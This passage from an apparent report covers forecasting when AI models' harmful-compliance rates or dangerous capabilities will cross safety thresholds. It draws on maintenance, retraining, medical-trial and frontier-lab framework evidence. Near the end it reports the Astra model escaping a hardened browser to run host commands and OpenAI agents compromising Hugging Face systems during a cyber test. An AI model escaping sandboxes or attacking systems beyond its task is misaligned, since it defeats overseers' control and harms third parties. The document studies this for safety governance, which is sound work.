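| Week 10 | 2 | 2.2 | yes | yes |

The error averages 2.2 weeks, but it falls from six weeks to almost nothing. Reporting it separately for each amount of remaining life is therefore more informative, especially around the lead time.

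The prognostic horizon measures how early the forecasts become reliable. It is how long before the crossing the forecasts come within a fixed margin of the actual crossing date and stay there. With a margin of 1.5 weeks, the horizon here is six weeks.

Alpha-lambda accuracy uses a margin that shrinks as the crossing approaches. Alpha is the allowed error as a share of the true remaining life, here 20%, and lambda is the fraction of the time between the first forecast and the crossing that has passed. A one-week error passes in week 6 (lambda = 0.4), when it is 17% of the six weeks remaining, but fails in week 8 (lambda = 0.6), when it is 25% of the four weeks remaining.

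A forecast can pass both tests and still lead to a late fix. The forecast in week 6 is that the crossing is seven weeks away, so an operator who needs six weeks to make a fix would wait another week before starting. The fix would then take effect in week 13, a week after the actual crossing. The operator should also count how often following the forecasts would have made the fix late.

These measures assess a single predicted date, but the operator needs to know whether its stated probabilities are right. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the times it gave a 16% chance of crossing within six weeks, the metric did cross about 16% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster that always states the historical average can be calibrated without distinguishing safe metrics from dangerous ones. The Brier score tests both qualities:

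(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the metric crossed within the period and 0 if it didn't. A lower average score is better. A forecast of 16% scores 0.71 if the metric crosses and 0.03 if it doesn't. Adding up the scores for each period from one to 26 weeks tests the whole distribution of crossing times. This sum is a weekly version of the continuous ranked probability score, which the study of fuel flow and cooling used. The sum also works for metrics that never cross, as long as the operator watched them for all 26 weeks.

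Checking calibration takes many cases. The operator needs about 54 independent forecasts of 16% to estimate how often the event actually occurs with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Weekly forecasts for the same deployment are far from independent because they mostly share one outcome.

### Testing the method on past metrics

An operator of AI models can backtest its forecasting method on metrics it has already recorded:

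1. Go back to a past week and hide everything the operator didn't know then, including later readings and unannounced releases.
2. Fit the model and record the stated chances of crossing within six and 12 weeks.
3. Move forward a week and repeat until the record ends.
4. Score the forecasts, and compare them with simple alternatives such as assuming no change or always stating the historical share of crossings.

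Forecasts need to be compared with simple alternatives. Liu's health-score forecasts for AI agents, described earlier, had a small average error but were hardly better than assuming no change.

A test can easily include information from after the forecast date by accident. *LAST-RAG*, which presents a system for choosing degradation models, warns that some selection methods use readings from after that date, or even from the unit's whole life. Testing many methods on the same records and keeping the best one also makes that method look better than it is. Adeel calls the C-MAPSS results retrospective because earlier comparisons had already used the same test engines. The operator should set aside a few complete deployments and use them only once, for the final test.

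Most past metrics will never have reached 5%, which leaves few crossings to test the method on. The operator can add more by also testing lower thresholds. For example, if a metric rose from 1% to 3%, the operator can check whether the method predicted when it would cross 2%. These tests show whether the method handles the noise and typical trends in the operator's metrics, though a metric may behave differently nearer the real threshold. Crossings of several thresholds by the same metric also count as little more than one independent case.

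Old readings may come from a different grader, so the operator should rescore stored responses with the current one. If somebody fixed or replaced a model before its metric crossed the threshold, the case is censored and shouldn't count as a false alarm, because the fix or replacement may have prevented a crossing that the forecast correctly predicted.

### Which lessons carry over to AI models?

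The P–F arithmetic and the scoring methods apply to any metric that approaches a threshold, but learning from a fleet is much harder for AI operators. One C-MAPSS subset has 260 training engines that all ran to failure, while an AI developer may have ten deployments and a handful of crossings. Engines mostly wear out one at a time, whereas an update to a shared model changes all its deployments at once, so even a hundred deployments of the same model may count as only one case.

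A developer could create more drift histories by making copies of a model drift on purpose, as Kaplan did with fine-tuning, much as engineers run test engines to failure. But forecasts that work on these copies may do much worse on live models. Similarly, the types of forecasting model that succeeded on simulated engines did much worse on real hard drives.

Engineers can forecast physical wear by extending its past path because wear usually continues until somebody repairs the machine. Most documented changes in AI models were abrupt shifts after an update, so path models suit only gradual changes with a known cause, such as conversations getting longer.

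AI operators can also keep an earlier model and switch back to it, whereas engineers can't return a worn bearing to its earlier condition. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. With a lead time of one day instead of six weeks, a few days' warning is enough, so the operator has much less need for a long-range forecast. But switching back helps only if the new version caused the rise. If users have found a jailbreak that also works on the old version, the operator still needs a new fix and enough warning to build it.

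## When does acting early beat waiting for the trigger?

A forecast gives the chance that a fix will come too late. Whether that chance justifies acting early depends on how much harm each of two mistakes would do. Acting too early burdens users for no benefit, as when a stricter filter blocks legitimate requests, while acting too late leaves the metric above the action threshold. This problem can be solved with the same arithmetic as a shopkeeper's decision about how much of a perishable product to order before knowing how much will sell.

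### The cost rule

Suppose a fix takes L weeks. Each week that it is in force before the metric would have crossed costs k, and each week that the metric spends above the threshold without it costs b. Now consider starting one week later. If the metric hasn't crossed by the time the fix takes effect, the delay saves k. If it has, the delay costs b. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as

k · P(T > start + L) > b · P(T ≤ start + L)

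and the best start is where the two sides are equal:

P(T ≤ start + L) = k/(k + b)

The rule needs only the ratio of b to k, and it works even if the metric may never cross the threshold. It assumes that the operator picks a date today and learns nothing more before that date.

In the running example, with a standard error of 0.25 points on the slope, the chance of crossing within the six-week lead time is 15.9%. Starting today is right if k/(k + b) is no more than 15.9%, or equivalently if b is at least about 5.3 times k. The table gives the best time to start for other ratios of b to k, and for a more precise forecast.

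| Cost of a late week | Best start, slope error 0.25 | Best start, slope error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| b = k | week 6 | week 6 |
| b = 3k | week 1.2 | week 3.5 |
| b = 5.3k | now | week 2.6 |
| b = 20k | now | week 1.2 |

When acting a week early does as much harm as acting a week late, the operator aims for the median crossing date, however precise the forecast is. The more harm a late week does, the more safety margin the operator needs before that date, and a less precise forecast makes the margin longer.

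Waiting for the formal trigger ensures that the fix is never in force before it is needed, but if the metric crosses and nothing else brings it down, it will spend six weeks above the threshold. Suppose a new model will replace this one in week 26. Starting today would put the fix in force for an average of nine weeks in which it wasn't needed, and would leave the metric above 5% for an average of 0.2 weeks, compared with 4.1 weeks under waiting. Starting today is therefore better if b, the loss from each week above 5%, is more than about 2.3 times k, the loss from each week of an unneeded fix.

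If b is less than about 2.2 times k, waiting for the trigger is better than acting on any date the operator could choose today, including the one the rule recommends. The trigger responds to how the metric actually moves, while a date chosen today depends only on today's forecast.

A common maintenance rule compares the costs of a single decision in a similar way. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, describe replacing a part once its chance of failing before the next decision exceeds the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. If a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, the cutoff is 10%. They note that this cutoff isn't optimal because it covers only one step ahead, while a new part also lowers later maintenance costs. An operator can't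 count on that benefit from a new model version, which may have problems of its own.

Kamariotis and colleagues also propose scoring a forecast by the decisions it leads to. Their score is the fraction by which the cost per unit of time exceeds what it would have been if the failure dates had been known, so a score of 0.3 means the decisions cost 30% more.

### What is another two weeks of data worth?

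Suppose there is a 25% chance that the metric will cross the threshold in exactly six weeks and a 75% chance that it will stay flat until the model retires in week 26. An operator who had to make a final decision today would start the fix if b were more than 3k. Now suppose the operator can wait two weeks for new readings before deciding.

| Policy | Cost if it crosses (25%) | Cost if it stays flat (75%) | Average cost |
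|---|---|---|---|
| Start today | 0 | 20k | 15k |
| Wait two weeks, data always right | 2b | 0 | 0.5b |
| Wait two weeks, data right 80% of the time | 2.8b | 3.6k | 0.7b + 2.7k |
| Wait for the trigger | 6b | 0 | 1.5b |

In the third row, an operator who wrongly concludes that the metric is flat waits for the trigger, and one who wrongly concludes that it is rising installs a fix for 18 weeks.

With perfect data, waiting two weeks beats starting today unless b is more than 30k, ten times the earlier figure. With data that are right 80% of the time, the cutoff is about 18k. That accuracy is realistic here, because the metric has to rise by half a point a week to cross in week 6, and two readings of 1,000 responses would distinguish that rise from a flat rate about 87% of the time. Two more readings would be much less informative if the metric were rising by 0.25 points a week, which is more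 typical.

Problems of this kind are called optimal stopping problems. The general solution works backward from the last possible decision. At each earlier date the operator compares two figures:

cost from here on = the smaller of (average cost of starting now) and (average cost of waiting for the next reading and then deciding optimally)

Waiting for the next reading has value only if that reading could change the decision. If the operator would start the fix regardless of the result, the operator should start it now.

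The example also assumes that a fix, once started, takes effect and stays in effect, but the operator can often cancel it. The operator could start building a filter today, check the new readings in two weeks, and drop the project if the metric is flat, losing only two weeks of engineering time. Or it could finish the filter and leave it switched off until the metric gets close to 5%. The filter wouldn't affect users until then, and k would be only the cost of keeping it ready.

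*Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) studies the similar problem of when to order a spare part that takes a fixed time to arrive. Storing a spare that arrives early costs money, but leaving the machine idle because the spare is late costs more. At each decision date, the method uses the latest forecast of the machine's remaining life to compare ordering now with waiting. On simulated data, including the C-MAPSS engines, the resulting policies did about as well as policies tuned on past failures and were much less prone to overfitting when there were few failures to learn from. An AI operator with only a handful of past threshold crossings would have the same reason to calculate its cutoff for acting from costs rather than tune it on those crossings.

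### Lasting harm, side effects and false alarms

Some harm doesn't end when the fix takes effect. If a model gives out working instructions for a weapon, the operator can't take them back. Suppose that crossing before the fix is ready causes a one-off harm B, in addition to b for each week. The balance becomes

k · P(T > a) = b · P(T ≤ a) + B · f(a)

where a is the week the fix takes effect and f(a) is the chance per week of crossing around that time. In the running example, f is about 8% a week in week 6. If b is only 2k, the original rule recommends waiting about two and a half weeks. A one-off harm worth at least 6.5k makes it right to start today.

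Fixes can also have lasting side effects. Retraining a model to correct one behavior may change another, as when Kaplan's training on correct medical advice made models refuse fewer harmful requests. If the metric is bound to cross eventually, the operator will face these side effects sooner or later, so they matter little in deciding when to act. But in the running example there is about a 30% chance that the metric won't reach 5% within 26 weeks, and then an early fix brings side effects without preventing a crossing in that period.

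The 15.9% also holds only if the estimated drift is real. If half of alarms like this one are false, and the metric is flat in those cases, the chance of crossing within six weeks falls to 7.9%. Starting today then requires b to be almost 12 times k.

As with weekly drift tests, false alarms accumulate if the operator recalculates the forecast every week and acts the first time the chance of crossing exceeds the cutoff.

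### Retraining by forecast cost

Researchers have tested rules like these on models whose accuracy falls as the world changes. The models are mostly small classifiers, and the fix is to retrain them on newer data.

To weigh prediction errors against retraining, someone has to put both in the same units. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an administrator who regards five seconds of training as equivalent to 150 wrong predictions. Their method, CARA, retrains once the estimated harm from keeping the old model passes a limit set using past data. One version compares the current harm with the limit, and another compares the total since the last retraining.

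CARA counts only the increase in errors that comes from changes in the data. If users start asking harder questions, the old model makes more mistakes, but retraining it on unchanged data would produce the same model. Likewise, retraining may not help when a compliance rate rises because users have changed what they ask for.

Regol and colleagues, whose forecasts of future error rates appeared earlier, use those forecasts to minimize the expected value of

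α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.9, one retraining costs as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong.

Sometimes an operator can use a bound to decide whether to retrain, without a forecast. Let g be the most that one extra period of newer training data can change the error rate. Over H periods, the best schedule has at most H − √(α/g) retrainings. With eight periods, g = 0.01 (1 percentage point) and α = 0.9, the bound is below zero, so the operator should never retrain. With α = 0.1, the bound is about 4.8, so the operator should retrain at most four times.

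In other cases the method forecasts the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the effects on later decisions. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two costs, rather than their averages, to avoid options that might turn out very expensive. This cautious version did better than a median-based one on five of the six datasets where both were tested.

They also tested three versions of CARA and three drift detectors. The best known of the detectors, ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent values and signals a change if their averages differ by more than expected by chance. In these tests, every signal led to retraining.

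The table shows results for one dataset, in which the models predicted whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, cumulative | 0.3 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
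| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN triggered an average of one retraining regardless of what retraining cost, because drift detectors don't factor in cost. The forecasting method did adjust to the cost, but when retraining was cheap, it retrained less than half as often as would have been best.

Across a range of α values, the forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, the basic version of CARA was slightly better. The gains were substantial on the electricity data and on a set of wildlife photographs, where the method closed roughly half the gap between the next-best method and perfect foresight. The gains were tiny on several other datasets, such as fake restaurant reviews, where the method scored 0.1293 and the next-best scored 0.1294.

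An operator may not need to know exactly how b compares with k. On a dataset of video-game reviews, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the value of α was far off.

### Why a fixed schedule beat the alarms

In those experiments, a retrained model was ready immediately. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) adds a lead time, during which the old model stays in service, and a limit on the number of retrainings. It compares four policies across 3,933 simulation runs: retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when the recent error rate passes a threshold, retraining when ADWIN signals a change, and never retraining.

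Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 examples, with drift beginning halfway through. The drift was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 steps) or recurring (the right answers switched between two patterns every 1,000 steps). Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main experiments, a new model took between 11 and 520 steps to enter service.

The table shows average accuracy after the drift began, for models that stayed unchanged between retrainings.

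| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold failed because it reacted to noise. Before any drift, the model was wrong about 24% of the time, and the policy retrained it when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeded 27%. An error rate measured on 200 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. With the shortest lead time, the policy retrained the model an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after it, because it had already used up its retraining allowance.

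ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual drift, it used just 30% of the retrainings it was allowed. Under the statistical bound in its original design, with the sensitivity and 500-example window that Dasari used, the error rates in the two halves of the window would have to differ by about 24 points for ADWIN to detect drift. An abrupt drift raised the error rate of an unchanged model by roughly 27 points, barely enough for detection. A gradual drift of the same size separates the two halves by only about 7 points at any time.

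The schedule used about half its retrainings before the drift, where they did no good, but it always had the other half left.

Under abrupt drift, a longer lead time raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%. The simulator didn't allow a new retraining while another was under way, so slow retraining kept the policy from wasting its whole allowance on noise. An operator could get the same benefit by setting a minimum interval between fixes. The restriction also cut the number of scheduled retrainings from 20 to about 10, because they were planned every 500 steps and the lead time was 520.

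Under recurring drift, the two alarm-based policies outperformed the schedule. They tended to retrain soon after each switch, when accuracy dropped, while the schedule's retraining coincided with the switches only by chance. However, the error threshold's 4.1-point lead over the schedule was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model also learned a little from every example. All four policies then had an accuracy of 77.1–77.4% on the artificial streams, because the model had usually adapted before any policy triggered retraining. This result depends on using a simple linear model and on receiving the correct answer immediately after each prediction. Deployed language models generally don't learn from each request, so the results for models that didn't learn from every example are closer to an AI operator's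 situation.

The advantage of schedules probably depends on the strict limit on retrainings. Regol and colleagues penalized each retraining instead of capping the number, and the 5% version of ADWIN had a lower total penalty than the periodic version of CARA on six of their seven datasets. A false alarm in their setting only adds the penalty for one retraining, but under Dasari's limit it can leave no retrainings for the real drift. An operator whose only safety team can build just a few fixes a year is closer to Dasari's setting.

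Rare events made the problem worse. Dasari considered using a dataset of payments of which 3.5% were fraudulent, but in 51 of 54 trial runs ADWIN used up its whole allowance on false alarms before the drift. Compliance at a rate of 2% is rarer still. Neither study tested a language model or a metric of harmful behavior, and the drift came from changes in the data rather than from a company's changes to its own model.

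### Two medical trials with opposite results

Medicine, unlike the AI literature, has large randomized trials that compare acting early with waiting for a measurement to reach a threshold. Two of the best known had opposite results.

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and for years doctors delayed treatment until a patient's count fell to a set level. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (2017), a history of the controversy, quotes patient representatives who wanted that level to be based on trial evidence instead of expert opinion, which relied mainly on observational data. The START trial (INSIGHT START Study Group, 2015, *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection*) enrolled adults with more than 500 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter. Half began treatment at once, and the others waited until their count fell to 350, they developed AIDS, or they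 needed treatment for another reason.

*A randomized, controlled trial of early versus late initiation of dialysis* (Cooper, Branley and colleagues, 2010) describes the IDEAL trial of when to start dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys are failing. One group was to start when their kidneys' estimated filtration rate was 10 to 14 milliliters per minute, and the other when it was 5 to 7.

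| | START (HIV) | IDEAL (dialysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,685 | 828 |
| Median start, early group | at once | 1.8 months |
| Median start, late group | 3 years | 7.4 months |
| Main outcome | serious illness or death | death |
| Early group | 42 patients (1.8%) | 152 patients (37.6%) |
| Late group | 96 patients (4.1%) | 155 patients (36.6%) |
| Hazard ratio, early against late | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62) | 1.04 (0.83 to 1.30) |

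Early HIV treatment cut the hazard of serious illness or death by more than half. Early dialysis made no detectable difference to survival, although the confidence interval includes a modest benefit or harm.

Expert reasoning beforehand would have been a poor guide. *When to start antiretroviral therapy* (2013) argued that it was "not unreasonable to hypothesize" that early HIV treatment was harmful, because people with a recent infection had so little near-term risk to reduce. Dialysis practice, by contrast, had been moving toward earlier starts. The share of US patients who started with an estimated filtration rate above 10 had risen from 19% in 1996 to 45% in 2005, with support from observational studies. Cooper and colleagues note that those studies were open to several biases, including lead-time bias. If researchers count survival from the first day of dialysis, patients who start earlier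 seem to live longer even if they die on the same date.

### Why did early treatment help in only one of them?

In START, most of the harm in the late group came before patients reached the threshold. Of the 96 patients in that group who became seriously ill or died, 57 had a most recent CD4 count above 500, and only five had one below 350. Even among patients whose most recent count was above 500, the late group had 1.1 events per 100 patient-years, against 0.6 in the early group. The START Study Group suggests that treatment helped partly by changing things that the CD4 count doesn't measure.

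The treatment was also easy to tolerate. Potentially life-threatening events other than AIDS affected 73 patients in each group. *Long Term Benefits from Early Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV Infection* (Babiker, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) followed the patients until 2021. By then nearly everyone was on treatment, and the late group's excess risk had shrunk substantially but not disappeared.

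In terms of the cost rule, k was small and waiting began to do harm long before the crossing. But the absolute benefit of acting early was modest, about one fewer event per 130 patient-years. Schechter (2018), in *Prioritization of antiretroviral therapy in patients with high CD4 counts*, argues that a temporary delay is safer for some patients, such as those who are under 30 or have little virus in their blood.

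Dialysis is a much heavier burden. *Effect of Dialysis Initiation Timing on Clinical Outcomes* (2014) lists infections, protein loss and a faster decline of the remaining kidney function among the possible complications of dialysis. According to *Variability in Reporting eGFR at Dialysis Initiation in Canada* (2023), a later analysis of IDEAL found that starting dialysis early raised its cost without improving quality of life.

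Doctors also closely watched the patients who waited, and could start dialysis as soon as symptoms appeared, whatever the filtration rate. They often did, and 76% of the late group started above the planned limit of 7. As a result, the average rate at the start of dialysis was 12.0 in the early group and 9.8 in the late group, a much smaller gap than planned. IDEAL therefore compared early treatment with careful watching, not with waiting for the filtration rate to fall to a set limit. Nobody in the trial died of uremia, the buildup of waste that dialysis prevents.

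Guidelines followed both results. The START investigators concluded that doctors should recommend treatment regardless of the CD4 count. Since IDEAL, dialysis guidelines have relied mainly on symptoms to decide when to start, though *Update of dialysis initiation timing in end stage kidney disease patients* (2023) still describes the best timing as unknown.

An AI operator can check for the pattern in START by recording the metric's value at the time of each serious incident. If most incidents happen while the compliance rate is well below 5%, a better forecast of the crossing won't prevent them. This could be common. Suppose users send 100,000 harmful requests a week and the rate climbs from 2% along the straight line. The model complies with about 42,000 of them in the 12 weeks before the crossing, and about 34,500 in the six weeks after it, while the fix is under way.

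If every harmful response does the same damage, crossing 5% does no extra harm, and the fix should take effect when the weekly harm it would prevent equals its weekly cost. If the two are equal at a rate of 5%, the operator should start in week 6, however uncertain the slope is, so that the fix takes effect in the week when the *expected* rate is 5%. If they are equal at 3%, the 5% threshold is too high. Uncertainty justifies an earlier start only if harm grows disproportionately as the rate rises, or if crossing the threshold does separate damage, such as breaking a commitment to a regulator.

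The lesson from IDEAL is to ask what would happen if the operator waited and the forecast was wrong. Waiting is safer when another signal would reveal the harm quickly and the remedy is fast. Both conditions roughly held for the flattering GPT-4o update, but not for Anthropic's routing bug, which went unfixed for a month.

An operator with many customers could also run its own trial by turning on a new filter early for a random half of them, then comparing serious incidents and wrongly blocked requests between the two halves. Wrongly blocked requests are common enough to count within days. Serious incidents may be too rare to compare, given that START followed 4,685 patients for an average of three years and recorded 138 events. The comparison would also be misleading if attackers who ran into the filter moved to accounts without it.

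## How do AI developers and regulators act before a threshold is reached?

Most thresholds that AI companies publish concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, rather than how often it misbehaves. These thresholds apply to successive models. One model's capabilities change little until somebody updates it or gives it better tools, so the trend to forecast is how capabilities change from one model to the next.

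Forecasting when a capability will cross its threshold is otherwise much like forecasting behavioral drift. A noisy measurement approaches a set level, the company tests only occasionally, and safeguards take time to build. Capabilities are easier to forecast because developers are trying to raise them, which makes the trend more likely to continue than drift in a compliance rate, and because developers can test a new model before anyone outside the company uses it. But safeguards don't bring a capability back below its threshold. The company expects its models to cross the threshold and tries to have safeguards ready when they do.

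### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centers on action thresholds called "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm.

Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the critical level, to flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It fully assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google commits to estimating how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses. It then draws up a response plan, which will usually center on safeguards.

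If progress speeds up and erodes the safety buffer, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. The arithmetic matches that of the P–F interval in maintenance. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, scores rise by 3 points a month, full assessments come every four months, and safeguards take two months to build. The buffer has to cover six months of progress, or 18 points, so the alert threshold should be 62. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the same buffer lasts only three months, and Google would have to test every month or lower the alert threshold to 44. With the threshold at 62, a new model that jumped from 60 to 85 would skip the buffer.

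As part of its response plan, Google may also raise the alert threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, for instance if a test turns out to be much easier than the real task. But the framework doesn't list the alert thresholds, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Google has moved one, or why.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked capability levels". A model reaches one of these when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and may consider what the model tends to do (its "propensities"). A behavioral metric could directly inform that assessment.

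### Can a small test budget hide a crossing?

An alert threshold is useful only if the tests show when a model reaches it. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what happens when evaluators lack the resources to run all the tests they need.

The simulation uses the research organization METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Bova extended METR's trend from early 2025, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months, in three-month steps from 2025 to 2030. The capability threshold was 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. Bova describes this as roughly two weeks, which is right if all 24 hours of each day count, but it is more than seven weeks of work for a person working 40 hours a week.

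A full evaluation covers tasks that the system would complete between 10% and 90% of the time. In METR's data, doubling a task's length roughly doubled the cost of having an AI system attempt it. When the budget falls short, the simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Because these are also the most expensive, halving the budget shortens the longest task they can include by only about half, and cutting the budget by 90% shortens it by a factor of eight or nine.

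Bova compared two ways of scoring the remaining tasks. The first, a weighted score, gives more credit for harder tasks and is meant to resemble current practice. The second, METR's method, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

With the weighted score, the evaluators detected the crossing late unless they had close to a full budget, and they became increasingly likely to miss it altogether. This happened because a system can't earn credit for tasks it isn't given. Unlike a delay caused by noise, this one wouldn't shrink if they repeated the easier tasks more often. METR's method showed no such lag even after large budget cuts, and Bova recommends using it more widely.

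That result probably overstates how well the method works. The simulated systems' success rates follow exactly the kind of curve the method fits, and Bova gave every system the same slope, although slopes in the real data varied a lot. If a real system did well on short tasks, a curve fitted to those tasks would put its horizon too high if it failed abruptly on long ones, and would miss the threshold crossing if it did unexpectedly well on them. Extrapolating to harder tasks, like extrapolating to later dates, is risky because the fitted curve may not hold beyond the data.

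The simulation's timeline also depends heavily on the growth rate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise, which means a doubling time of seven and a half months or less. A system with a horizon of eight hours is just over five doublings short of Bova's threshold. It would reach the threshold in about three years if its horizon doubled every seven months, but in 21 months if it doubled every four.

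### Forecasts under the EU Code

The EU explicitly asks developers for forecasts in its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

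The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. Under Measure 1.1, each developer defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a developer could estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by June and a 60% chance by December. These probabilities are values of P(T ≤ t), with the next risk tier as the threshold.

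Other parts of the Code tell developers how to inform these forecasts and when to act on them:

- Under Measure 3.5, developers use their best efforts to gather information for the estimates by monitoring models already on the market.
- Under Measure 4.1, they add a safety margin that takes into account the uncertainty of their assessments, including how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that kept forecasting crossings too late would therefore need a wider margin.
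- Under Measure 4.2, they act if the risks are unacceptable *or* if they can reasonably foresee that the risks soon will be. The possible actions include adding safeguards, restricting the model and withdrawing it.

The Code doesn't define "soon." To be useful, the period has to be at least as long as it takes to build the safeguards.

These rules could also cover drift. Developers define the tiers by capabilities but may add propensities, such as a compliance rate. They must reassess their safety frameworks if safeguards are likely to become materially less effective, and a compliance rate rising toward 5% would be good evidence of that.

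Developers may base their estimates partly on forecasts they produce together. This could help, since no single company has seen many crossings, although pooling won't remove a bias that all the companies share. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the EU's AI Office, is an obvious place to organize this. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of the group's meeting on July 17, 2026, records no decision on pooled forecasts. At that meeting, the AI Office explained how data on the use of deployed models can feed into risk assessments.

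Regulators also have to check developers' forecasts. When the Commission published the safety chapter, the experts who had led its drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking trends at the frontier, and they recommended a technical foresight unit. Without staff to do this work, the Office has little basis for challenging a developer's estimate of when a threshold will be crossed.

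### What have OpenAI and Anthropic committed to?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act.

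Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each capability level to the safeguards it would require. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), has main chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, some of which are subject to external review. Its notes on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are in an appendix. Both companies signed the EU Code, so both have agreed to supply the same timeline estimates as Google.

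### Acting when nobody can rule out a crossing

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple developers added safeguards before confirming that a new model needed them, because their tests couldn't rule out that it would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards that May, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology in July.

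Here the uncertainty is about whether the model has already crossed the threshold. If a week without needed safeguards does 20 times as much harm as a week with unneeded ones, a 5% (1 in 20) chance that it has crossed is enough to justify the safeguards.

OpenAI has also responded to a trend before its models reached a threshold. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates in capture-the-flag contests, which test hacking skills, rose from 27% in August to 76% by November 2025. OpenAI said that future models could reach the High level in cybersecurity and began strengthening its defenses. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High.

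In the clearest case so far, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

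On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

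If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. Acting early had drawbacks too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold on August 18.

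Some of the slowdown was a response to harm that had already happened, so that part shouldn't count as a success for forecasting. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

The precaution over Astra turned out to be warranted, but one confirmed case can't show how often such precautions are. To estimate that, someone would have to go back and determine whether models like Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had actually crossed their thresholds. Companies have little incentive to do this once the safeguards are in place.

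### A model that failed its tests

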